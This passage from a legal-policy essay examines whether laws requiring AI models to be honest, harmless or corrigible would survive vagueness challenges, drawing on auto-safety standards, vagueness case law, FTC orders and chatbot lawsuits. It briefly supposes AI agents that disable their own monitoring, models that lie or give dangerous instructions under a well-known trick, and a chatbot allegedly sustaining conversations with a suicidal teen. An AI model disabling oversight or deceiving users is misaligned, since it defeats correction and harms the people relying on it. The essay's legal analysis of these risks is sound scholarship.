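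A defense of this kind protects a company from a penalty but does not invalidate the standard. Standard 210 remained in force, and NHTSA could specify the position of the block for future cars. Because the standard had omitted that detail, owners of the 1995 models that Chrysler had not yet repaired were left with anchorages that had failed the test with the block in one plausible position. The government never claimed that the cars were unsafe. If it had, it could have sought a recall for a safety defect, which does not require a violation of a standard.

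### Automatic emergency braking

Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 on instructions from Congress, covers automatic emergency braking, which is closer to AI than seat belts or ordinary brakes are. The system must detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and apply the brakes if the driver does not. In the track tests, the car must stop or slow enough to avoid touching the target, and when the target is a vehicle, this applies at speeds up to 62 miles per hour. The manufacturer decides when and how hard the system brakes.

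Carmakers and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, arguing that the no-contact requirement was impracticable because no car had yet met it in every run. NHTSA (2024) replied that one reasonably priced car had avoided contact in all its 2023 tests except three of the five runs in one scenario, where it hit the vehicle ahead at about 3 miles per hour or less. The agency added that Congress lets it require improvements in technology, as the Sixth Circuit had held in the airbag case.

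The Alliance also wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven. Under Standard 127, one failure is enough for noncompliance, and there is no maximum number of runs. The difference is large for any system whose behavior varies slightly between runs. If a car avoids contact in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding in at least five out of seven but only a 48% chance of succeeding in all seven. Even a car that succeeds 99% of the time would have a 37% chance of completing a hundred runs without a failure.

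NHTSA refused, saying that its ordinary brake standard allows repeated attempts because human test drivers vary, whereas a robot presses the pedal in Standard 127 tests that involve driver braking. It also said that repeated runs on one track would not even out differences between tracks. This is a good answer to part of the complaint but a weaker one to the Alliance's point about variation in the sensing itself. On that point, NHTSA relied on its expectation that cars designed for the standard would vary less than the ones it had tested.

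The road surface became an issue again when the Alliance said that a hot track is slightly more slippery than a cold one, and that differences in ambient conditions could change stopping distance by 8 to 10 feet or more. NHTSA replied that the temperature limits were generally consistent with those in its existing standards, which had worked well for years.

The industry found a clear error in one NHTSA test, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The car should pass that vehicle at a distance of one meter, but NHTSA had allowed a tolerance of 0.15 meters in the car's path and 0.1 meters in the parked vehicle's position, which together could reduce the gap to 0.75 meters. The Alliance calculated that a very narrow car would then have 0.15 seconds to recognize the pedestrian and start braking, instead of 0.35. NHTSA confirmed the problem with its own calculations and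 rewrote the tolerances. The error occurred even though the test was fully specified and each tolerance was reasonable by itself.

Other answers look more vulnerable after *Paccar*. The standard does not directly limit how far NHTSA may drive a car before testing it, and the Alliance feared that the agency could wear out the tires and then fail the car. NHTSA replied that the rules on fuel and battery charge limit the distance in practice, and that it was competent to recognize a failure caused by wear and would not count it. That last assurance is informal and depends on the agency's judgment. NHTSA also declined to define "malfunction" and "imminent", although the system must warn the driver of a malfunction and brake when a collision is imminent. It removed "imminent" from the track test for a vehicle ahead, where the result depends on whether the car hits that vehicle. The word remains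 in a general requirement that has no test, and manufacturers must certify that they comply with its plain meaning.

No court has ruled on these arguments. The Alliance petitioned the D.C. Circuit on January 17, 2025, three days before a change of administration. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, and that it was still on hold in April 2026. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The proposal would also clarify the tolerances for test speeds and add a procedure for checking malfunction warnings, which the agency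 had refused to include in the regulation two years earlier. NHTSA is inviting comments on whether the standard is practicable. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

Carmakers already install automatic braking, so the dispute is over how well it must work. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026), from an insurance industry research group, reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to put it on nearly all their light vehicles. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the postponement unnecessary and dangerous (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

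NHTSA is considering standards for software that does all the driving. During the first Trump administration, it worried that the endless variety of road situations might make objective and practicable standards for such software impossible. In a January 2026 speech, *SAE Government/Industry Meeting*, agency head Morrison said that the technology and people's understanding of it had since progressed, and that NHTSA was looking at ways to assure safety through regulation. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would seek comment on how to assess these vehicles. The agency expects to identify particular driving skills and test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

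## When courts strike down vague requirements, and when they do not

A developer could argue that an AI law is void for vagueness even if the law has no objective-terms clause and the legislature publishes every test condition in advance. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because courts have upheld criminal laws with words at least as loose as "honest".

### Two concerns and a sliding scale

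In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that the vagueness doctrine is meant to let people know how to obey a law and to keep officials from enforcing it against whomever they choose.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ordinance in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), largely because of the second concern. The ordinance allowed police to order a group to move on if they believed one member belonged to a gang and the group was standing around "with no apparent purpose". Anyone who refused committed a crime. Officers gave more than 89,000 such orders in three years, and each officer decided what counted as an apparent purpose. The lead opinion contrasted the ordinance with laws that only regulate business and require intent.

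That contrast goes back to 1982, when Justice Thurgood Marshall, in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates*, explained how the required clarity varies from law to law. A village in Illinois required shops to get a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop called Flipside sued before anyone had enforced the ordinance against it. Marshall listed four factors:

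- Courts are more lenient on economic regulation, because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means.
- They are more lenient on civil penalties than on criminal ones.
- A requirement of intent can make up for some vagueness, since a person who must know what they are doing is less likely to break the law by accident.
- They are stricter when a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech. Marshall called this factor perhaps the most important.

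The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* notes that the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance without a dissent. "Marketed for use" referred to the shopkeeper's own choices, such as displaying pipes next to magazines about drugs, which a shopkeeper knows.

The legal scholar Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these factors "blunt categorizations". For example, a civil fine on a company for what its chatbot says is economic regulation and possibly also a restriction on speech, so the factors conflict, and Marshall did not say how to weigh them. Rice adds that even the stricter review hardly amounts to a strong presumption against a law.

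### Words that failed

In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying" to passers-by. The Court accepted that everybody knows what the word means. But what annoys one person may not annoy another, so a group could not know whether it was breaking the law until it knew who would walk past. The Court distinguished the ordinance from an imprecise standard that people can still understand, because in the ordinance "no standard of conduct is specified at all".

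*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal statute that raised the penalty for illegally possessing a gun from at most ten years in prison to at least fifteen if the defendant had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as violent any crime whose conduct "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to consider the ordinary case of the crime rather than what the defendant had done. They had to estimate how dangerous that imagined case was and decide whether it was dangerous enough. The Supreme Court had tried four times since 2007 to make the clause workable before striking it down.

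Justice Scalia's opinion allows laws to use words like "serious" and "risk". He saw no problem with the many statutes that ask a jury whether someone's conduct created a substantial risk, because the jury has real events to judge. In *Johnson* the judges had only an imagined crime. An AI law that penalized a developer because its model "ordinarily presents a serious risk of deceiving users" would come close to the same problem, since a court would have to decide what an ordinary conversation is. A law that penalized an actual deception would avoid it. *Johnson* also rejected the idea that a vague clause is valid as long as some conduct clearly falls within it.

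The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had long treated a single swear word on air as too brief to be indecent. In 2004 it changed that policy and applied the new one to programs from 2002 and 2003. ABC and its affiliated stations faced fines of about $1.24 million over roughly seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set the decisions aside because the broadcasters had no notice of the new policy when the programs aired, much as Chrysler had no notice of where the block had to go. The case often appears in lists of vagueness cases, but the Court did not hold any wording too vague or decide whether the indecency policy itself was vague. For AI, the case means that a regulator that changes its reading of "deceptive" after a model's release cannot penalize the developer for outputs the model produced before the change.

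### Words that survived

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to restrain trade, and by 1913 the Supreme Court had read it to cover only undue restraints. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a turpentine company argued that nobody could tell in advance which restraints a jury would find undue. Justice Holmes rejected the argument, writing that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on estimating "some matter of degree" as a jury later will. Companies have been subject to the Act's open terms ever since.

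Unlike *Nash*, *Grayned* involved speech. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 demonstrators outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, and a court fined him $25 under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The law was criminal and restricted a protest, so it faced the strictest version of the test. The Supreme Court upheld it only a year after *Coates*. The Rockford law differed from the one in *Coates* because anyone can see whether a class has had to stop, but can't know in advance what will annoy a stranger.

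In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court also upheld a law that makes it a crime to knowingly give terrorist groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance", even as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups how to petition the United Nations. It thought these words required much less subjective judgment than "annoying".

Courts tolerate vague criteria that involve questions of degree, including in criminal law and sometimes in laws about speech. They are much less tolerant when a violation depends on how some unknown person will react, or on a situation that a judge has to invent.

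### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

A rule on what a chatbot may tell people regulates words, and enforcing it requires reading them. If the First Amendment protects those words, a court will apply the strict vagueness test. The law would also face a free speech challenge that clear drafting would not resolve.

The argument that the First Amendment protects a model's output does not require the model to have rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to include in a feed as the company's own expression, and a developer can argue the same about its choices in training a model. Users have a claim too. In an Arkansas social media case, Chief Judge Timothy Brooks notes in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the First Amendment protects a person's right to receive the speech of others. If that right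 extends to text that no human wrote, a user could rely on it whether or not the model counts as a speaker.

However, no person chooses a chatbot's sentences, and usually nobody at the company reads them before the user does. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, concurring, wondered whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot he had been talking to. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

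A more recent ruling on feeds supports the same conclusion. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Edward Davila (2026) refused requests by TikTok, Meta and Google to block the parts of a California law that restrict personalized feeds for minors. The judge treated such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. A chatbot is harder to describe as a mirror, because it composes new sentences and its developer has trained it to follow a written specification of its behavior. The more closely a developer specifies a model's character, the more the output resembles the developer's own expression.

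The subject of the rule matters as well. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, but it can protect other deliberate falsehoods. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A legislature could therefore prohibit a shop's chatbot from misstating the warranty with little constitutional risk, but a rule that every model be honest on every topic would be much more open to challenge. None of this is settled. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a University of Florida overview, finds that courts are relying on traditional doctrines and that the results are less stable as AI cases move from discrimination and copyright into speech.

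### NetChoice v. Bonta and other online safety rulings

Courts have said little about vague AI laws, so the best guide is a series of rulings on laws that protect children online. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, brought many of these cases.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 prohibits an online business from using a child's personal information in ways the business knows, or has reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's health or "well-being". It allows some other uses of data only if the business has a compelling reason to think they are in "the best interests of children". Penalties are up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that these terms were probably too vague and kept the provisions on hold.

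California had offered clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child to an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Judge Milan Smith replied in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) that sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings were the difficult cases, and that the Act gave no guidance on them. The Act also referred to detriment to "a child", so a company with millions of young users could be liable because one of them reacted badly.

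The state argued that "best interests" was a familiar phrase, since family courts use it every day to decide custody. Smith agreed that it works there. A family judge applies it to one child after hearing the facts of that child's life, whereas a website would have to decide beforehand what is best for every child who might visit. "Honest" and "reasonable" could likewise become too vague if they were moved from a trial about one statement into a rule for a product that holds millions of conversations.

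The words "reason to know" did not cure the provision's vagueness either. A knowledge requirement helps when a person has to know some definite fact, but here the business had to know whether something was "materially detrimental", and that phrase was itself unclear. The trial judge rejected a vagueness challenge to another open-ended requirement in the Act, that businesses estimate users' ages with "a reasonable level of certainty" or give everyone the protections meant for children. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order blocking that requirement because NetChoice had not built the factual record that its free speech challenge needed.

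In the Arkansas case, Brooks reached different conclusions about whether two sections of the same statute were vague. One section prohibited any design, algorithm or feature that a platform knew or should have known "causes a user to" buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Those results are reasonably clear, but Brooks, relying on *Coates*, found that the section did not say what a platform had to do or avoid, and that whether a platform broke the law depended on the sensitivities of some unspecified user. The other section prohibited platforms from "knowingly and willfully" connecting a minor with content that promotes self-harm. Brooks thought this section was probably not vague, because it described particular conduct and required intent, but blocked it on free speech grounds.

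Courts have since ruled against similar wording again. In April 2026, a federal judge found that another Arkansas law was probably void where it made platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behaviour in minors (Mealey's, *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors' Social Media Access Law*, 2026). In December 2025, a court called parts of a Texas law on app stores "unconstitutionally vague" (quoted in the Texas Tribune).

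These rulings are preliminary judgments about what a court will probably decide later, and they are not a complete defeat for the states. Other states' laws contain the terms that failed in California (Marmor, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*), so more challenges are likely. But Ariel Fox Johnson, a lawyer who filed a brief on California's side, stresses in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attempts to overturn two of the state's laws. In Florida, a judge described a social media law as "literally impossible" to obey and still sent the case to trial, according to Masnick, a blogger on technology policy.

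### Three clauses for an AI law

Suppose a legislature enacted "models shall be honest", with civil fines for developers. Under *Hoffman Estates*, two factors would favour the law, because it regulates businesses and carries no criminal penalty. Two would count against it, because it has no intent requirement and it regulates what models say. "Honest" is less vague than "annoying", because whether a model asserts something it represents as false does not depend on who is listening. If the law defined dishonesty as making such an assertion, the clause would begin to look like the imprecise but understandable standard that the Court described in *Coates*.

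The clause also sets no threshold for the number of lies, so a developer whose model answers a billion questions a year could not tell whether one lie would break the law or a thousand would. If one is enough, nearly every developer is probably in violation and the regulator can pick its targets, which the second half of the doctrine is supposed to prevent. The clause would probably survive if courts decide that model output is not protected speech, but it would be in real danger of being struck down if they decide that it is.

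"Models shall not produce harmful output" would do worse, because it is close to "materially detrimental". The same paragraph about sleeping pills is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in despair, and an accurate answer about a bad diagnosis can upset a patient for months. Limiting the clause to civil penalties against businesses would not be enough to save it, as California found. Adding "knowingly" would not be enough either, for the reason Smith gave.

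The legislature could fix much of this vagueness by naming the harm. If it banned giving instructions for making any chemical weapon on an official list, developers would know what their models must not do, no matter who asks. The legislature could also leave the details to an agency. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court said that a federal court reviewing a state law must consider any narrower reading the enforcing agency has put forward, so published guidance can help a vague term survive a challenge.

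A narrower honesty clause might prohibit a developer from knowingly releasing a model that misstates prices or warranty terms to customers. A company that saw its model do this in evaluations and released it unchanged would have little basis for claiming it had no fair warning that it could be held liable.

Unlike the others, a clause on corrigibility, such as "a model shall stop when an authorised operator tells it to", regulates conduct in which a court would be unlikely to see much speech, so the lenient test for economic regulation should usually apply. The statute would need to define who is authorised and how quickly the model must stop, but business regulations routinely include such definitions. Passing the court's test would not show that anyone can check whether a model complies.

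### Whether a court has ruled on model behaviour

In October 2026 New York banned what the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes as unsafe behaviour by companion chatbots. If a statute of this kind prohibited "unsafe" behaviour without defining the word, it would be open to the objection that succeeded in California. A statute that listed particular behaviours would be more likely to survive that objection.

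No US court appears to have decided yet whether a requirement about a model's behaviour is too vague. The nearest case is a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the law bans technology that generates a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. In practice the law requires refusals, since a general image model can comply only by declining certain requests. xAI challenged the law as a restriction on speech, and AI Challenge Watch does not list vagueness among xAI's legal theories. That may be because the law's wording is fairly specific.

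On September 4, Judge Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, but he promised that the constitutional issues will receive "full consideration", according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*. On October 2, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the law, which is not a final ruling that the law is invalid.

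Other AI cases are less relevant to the question. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order decided nothing about the law's wording. xAI has also challenged a California law on disclosing training data, and the state is defending a trial court's refusal to block it, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That law governs what companies publish about their models. Other laws cover election deepfakes, and Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* describes a September 2026 ruling against one of them on free speech grounds. Those laws apply to people who use AI to make or spread videos.

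### Legal certainty in the European Union

The EU's counterpart is the principle of legal certainty, which the Court of Justice applies to EU legislation and to national measures that implement it. Rules must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee their effects, especially when the rules can cost them money. Rules can still use general terms. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation when France convicted a supermarket manager under a loosely worded definition of medicinal products, partly because a professional can be expected to take legal advice. The Court of Justice draws on that court's case law. The EU's AI Act depends on courts accepting such wording. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely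 to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibition give developers examples but do not bind the courts.

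## Reasonable care as an alternative to measurement

If nobody can write a satisfactory test for honesty, a legislature could instead require developers to take reasonable care. Negligence law already imposes that duty on most businesses. But courts accept vague wording more readily when they decide whether a company did wrong than when they order it to do better. Two data security cases involving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, illustrate this difference.

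### Reasonable security in two courts

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005, somebody installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. Strangers could then use LimeWire to download a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. The FTC decided that LabMD's security as a whole was unreasonable, and therefore unfair under the FTC Act. It ordered the company to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information for at least twenty years.

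The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence broke the law. He then imagined the FTC asking a court to hold LabMD in contempt for violating the order because its program lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The court cannot determine from the order which expert is right, and contempt requires clear and convincing proof, so the FTC must lose. If the court told LabMD to add x anyway, it would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it, and the FTC could come back for y and then z until the court was running LabMD's computer department.

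Penalties for disobeying an FTC order could reach $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one, and Tjoflat thought imposing them under an imprecise order might deny due process. The opinion also describes an order that could have worked, one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

Parts of the FTC's order were specific. It required LabMD to name an employee responsible for security and to obtain an assessment from an independent professional every two years, and a judge could easily check whether the company had done either. The court still vacated the whole order. An AI developer could likewise object that an order to run "a program reasonably designed to keep the model honest" is too vague, but could hardly say that about an order to hire an outside assessor by June and hand over the report.

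Three years earlier, the Third Circuit had apparently reached the opposite result in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers broke into the systems of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. They allegedly compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and caused $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to the law firm Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC had no data security rule and sued under the general ban on unfair practices. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required.

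The court rejected the argument. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A company can weigh those harms and benefits itself, and due process does not entitle it to a rule that leaves no close cases. Wyndham's case did not look close, because the FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points in its network and used no encryption for some customer files.

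Wyndham was also entitled to less notice than Chrysler was in the seat belt case. Chrysler could insist on "ascertainable certainty" about what the rule required because NHTSA was interpreting its own regulation, and an agency's interpretation can be hard to predict. In *Wyndham*, the court was interpreting a statute itself, using methods that a company's lawyers can also use. A developer accused of violating an open-ended statute may therefore have a weaker notice defense than one that failed a detailed government test that left out a condition.

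The two decisions are compatible because one applies the vague word to past conduct and the other to future conduct. In a lawsuit over past conduct, a court hears what the company did, what a better precaution would have cost and who got hurt, and it judges only those facts. An order governs future conduct, and disobeying it is an offense in itself, so the company must be able to tell from the wording what it has to do. *LabMD* concerned an order, and it did not decide that reasonable care is too vague to be law.

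After the ruling, WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* advised that companies could now insist on orders limited to specific practices. The FTC rewrote its orders, but those it issued in 2019 kept the open-ended duty to maintain a comprehensive security program and added requirements that a judge can check. The orders required safeguards matched to the failures in each case, such as yearly staff training, encryption, access controls and a system for installing software updates. A senior executive also had to certify compliance every year. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, named *LabMD* as one reason for the changes.

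### Killer whales and truck wheels

Some agencies routinely enforce broadly worded duties. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires every employer to keep its workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Department of Labor relies on the clause where no specific standard exists. The department must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

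No workplace standard covers killer whales. In February 2010, a whale called Tilikum pulled a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, into a pool at SeaWorld in Orlando and killed her. The department cited SeaWorld under the clause and proposed a $70,000 penalty for a willful violation. An administrative law judge at an independent review commission found the violation serious but not willful, cut the penalty to $7,000 and required SeaWorld to protect trainers during shows with barriers or distance. In *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision 2–1. SeaWorld argued that the clause had not given it fair notice, but Judge Rogers pointed to the company's own incident reports and its special precautions for Tilikum, which showed that it knew of the danger. The required measures were feasible because SeaWorld had already adopted many of them.

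Judge Kavanaugh, dissenting, objected that the danger was part of the show. The department had never claimed the power to forbid tackling in football or high speeds in car racing, and he thought Congress had not asked it to decide which risks willing performers may take. Rogers answered that SeaWorld could still put on shows with the trainers further from the whales. But the dissent has a point about open duties in general, because an agency with a "recognized hazards" clause for AI could in effect ban companion chatbots without any legislator having voted on them.

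Such a clause would be strongest against an AI developer that has documented the problem. A company that published test results in which its agents disabled their monitoring could hardly deny that it recognized the hazard. This gives companies a reason to test less, although an agency can also rely on what the rest of the industry knows. The agency would often find it harder to show that a feasible remedy exists, because a developer may not know how to stop a model from lying, whereas SeaWorld could move its trainers farther from the whales.

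Vehicle law also imposes an open-ended duty: manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects even if the vehicles meet every standard. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, often under overloaded campers, the D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable misuse but not from ordinary wear. NHTSA can therefore use reports of failures to force a recall, without a crash test. By analogy, a developer would have trouble defending a model that gives out dangerous instructions whenever users try a well-known trick, since the trick is foreseeable misuse.

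NHTSA came to depend on this power. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, recount that the agency mainly wrote standards until 1974, often pushing manufacturers towards technology they did not want. It then lost badly in court, and Congress turned against it. Judges were much friendlier to recalls, and by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing rules. When it resumed rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. They attribute this to an American legal culture that distrusts coercion in advance but accepts punishment afterwards.

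Recalls have been easier to defend in court, but it is much less clear that they work. In some years NHTSA has recalled more vehicles than dealers sold new, yet Mashaw and Harfst find that recalls have "no demonstrable systemic effect on motor vehicle safety". They also suspect that waiting for the industry to adopt airbags led to more deaths. Their history is disputed. As they acknowledge, the law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the empirical evidence does not support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls.

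AI recalls might be more complete than vehicle recalls, because many car owners don't bring their recalled cars to a dealer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, but it can't replace copies that people have downloaded onto their own machines.

### Judging a machine as if it were a careful driver

Automated driving is the nearest precedent for a legal standard of machine behaviour, and some lawmakers have based that standard on how well a good human would drive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with the aim that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British criminal law already uses this comparison. A motorist commits the crime of dangerous driving by driving far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and juries apply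 that test without measuring instruments.

The benchmark is higher than the standard the average driver meets, since a careful and competent driver is not drunk or looking at a phone. However, software could meet it across a fleet and fail it in a single crash. The software might cause far fewer deaths per mile than good drivers do, but occasionally hit a stationary fire engine that any of them would have avoided. A jury would be judging that one crash, while a regulator could approve the same software because the Act's safety principles concern the general level of safety.

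Engineers can also turn the imaginary driver into numbers. A United Nations regulation of 2020 on automated lane keeping came with guidance that models an attentive human, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognize a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometers per hour, or 16.7 meters per second, the car travels

16.7 × (0.4 + 0.75) ≈ 19 meters

before it begins to slow down. If another car cuts in so closely that this driver could not avoid a crash, the system may fail to avoid it too. Anyone who runs the calculation gets the same answer, so an open benchmark has become something close to an objective test, at least for cars that cut in on a motorway.

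A wider UN regulation on automated driving followed in June 2026, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Drafts called for both tests and a safety case from the manufacturer, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The vote did not make the regulation law in the United States, where NHTSA would first have to write its own rule.

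Current American standards specify how well a car's brakes must work but, with few exceptions, not when software should use them. NHTSA made this distinction in June 2026, when it proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will drive. It called whether the brakes act appropriately in a given situation "an independent question". That month it also withdrew a proposed voluntary program for automated vehicles. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary program too weak. Bills in Congress would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving, but they have not passed.

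In the meantime, NHTSA uses its defect powers. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas. Covington quotes the agency as saying the crashes involved the software's "competence" at changing lanes and responding to other vehicles or to objects partly blocking the lane. No standard defines competence in those maneuvers. NHTSA reviewed video of the incidents and the reports the company had to file, and it can compare the driving with what anyone would expect.

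Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, wants more certainty than a reasonable care standard provides. Owens is an executive at the self-driving company Nuro and once ran NHTSA, so this is an informed industry view. Owens proposes that regulators publish representative traffic scenarios covering most of what a car will meet, and that companies share data about unusual ones. Measurements could then establish whether a car passes the common scenarios, but the rare ones would still need judgment.

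The human benchmark would also work for AI models that do a job people already do. A court could ask whether a chatbot explained a drug's side effects as a careful and competent pharmacist would, and could hear testimony from pharmacists. It could judge honesty in selling in much the same way. Corrigibility has no such benchmark, because nobody expects a competent employee to let the boss rewrite their values or switch them off. The benchmark is also easier to apply to driving, because a crash is easier to recognize than a lie that the user believes.

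### What the chatbot suits count as a defect

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, and its first large test on language models is under way. *Garcia* concerns a 14-year-old who killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. Judge Conway had to decide whether the app was a product, and let the claims proceed only so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app. A chatbot's failure to refuse a request is harder to classify, because the developer's training produced it but the harm came through words.

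The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will probably not answer that question. (Tech Justice Law, an organization that represents plaintiffs in these suits, still listed it as active in February.)

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and then killed himself. No court has tested their allegations. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* invokes both of California's tests for a defective design, neither of which depends on a measurement. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits.

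The parents list three defects in GPT-4o, the model that Adam used. First, they say OpenAI's published specification gave the model conflicting instructions, telling it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. Second, ChatGPT never ended the conversations, although OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents contrast this with ChatGPT's outright refusal to reproduce copyrighted books, which they offer as proof that a safer design was feasible, though a request for a named book is surely easier to recognize than a particular teenager in danger. Third, they say OpenAI designed a set of features, including memory and expressions of empathy, to make users dependent.

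Adam's parents also criticize the testing. They say OpenAI's later documentation shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on single-question tests of requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% on tests with several turns of conversation, which are closer to how Adam used it. If the law had set the single-question test as its standard, GPT-4o would have complied. Under a duty of reasonable care, a jury could still find that the company should have used a better test. This may be the best argument for keeping that duty even after a measurable standard exists, as vehicle law does.

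OpenAI's answer mostly disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

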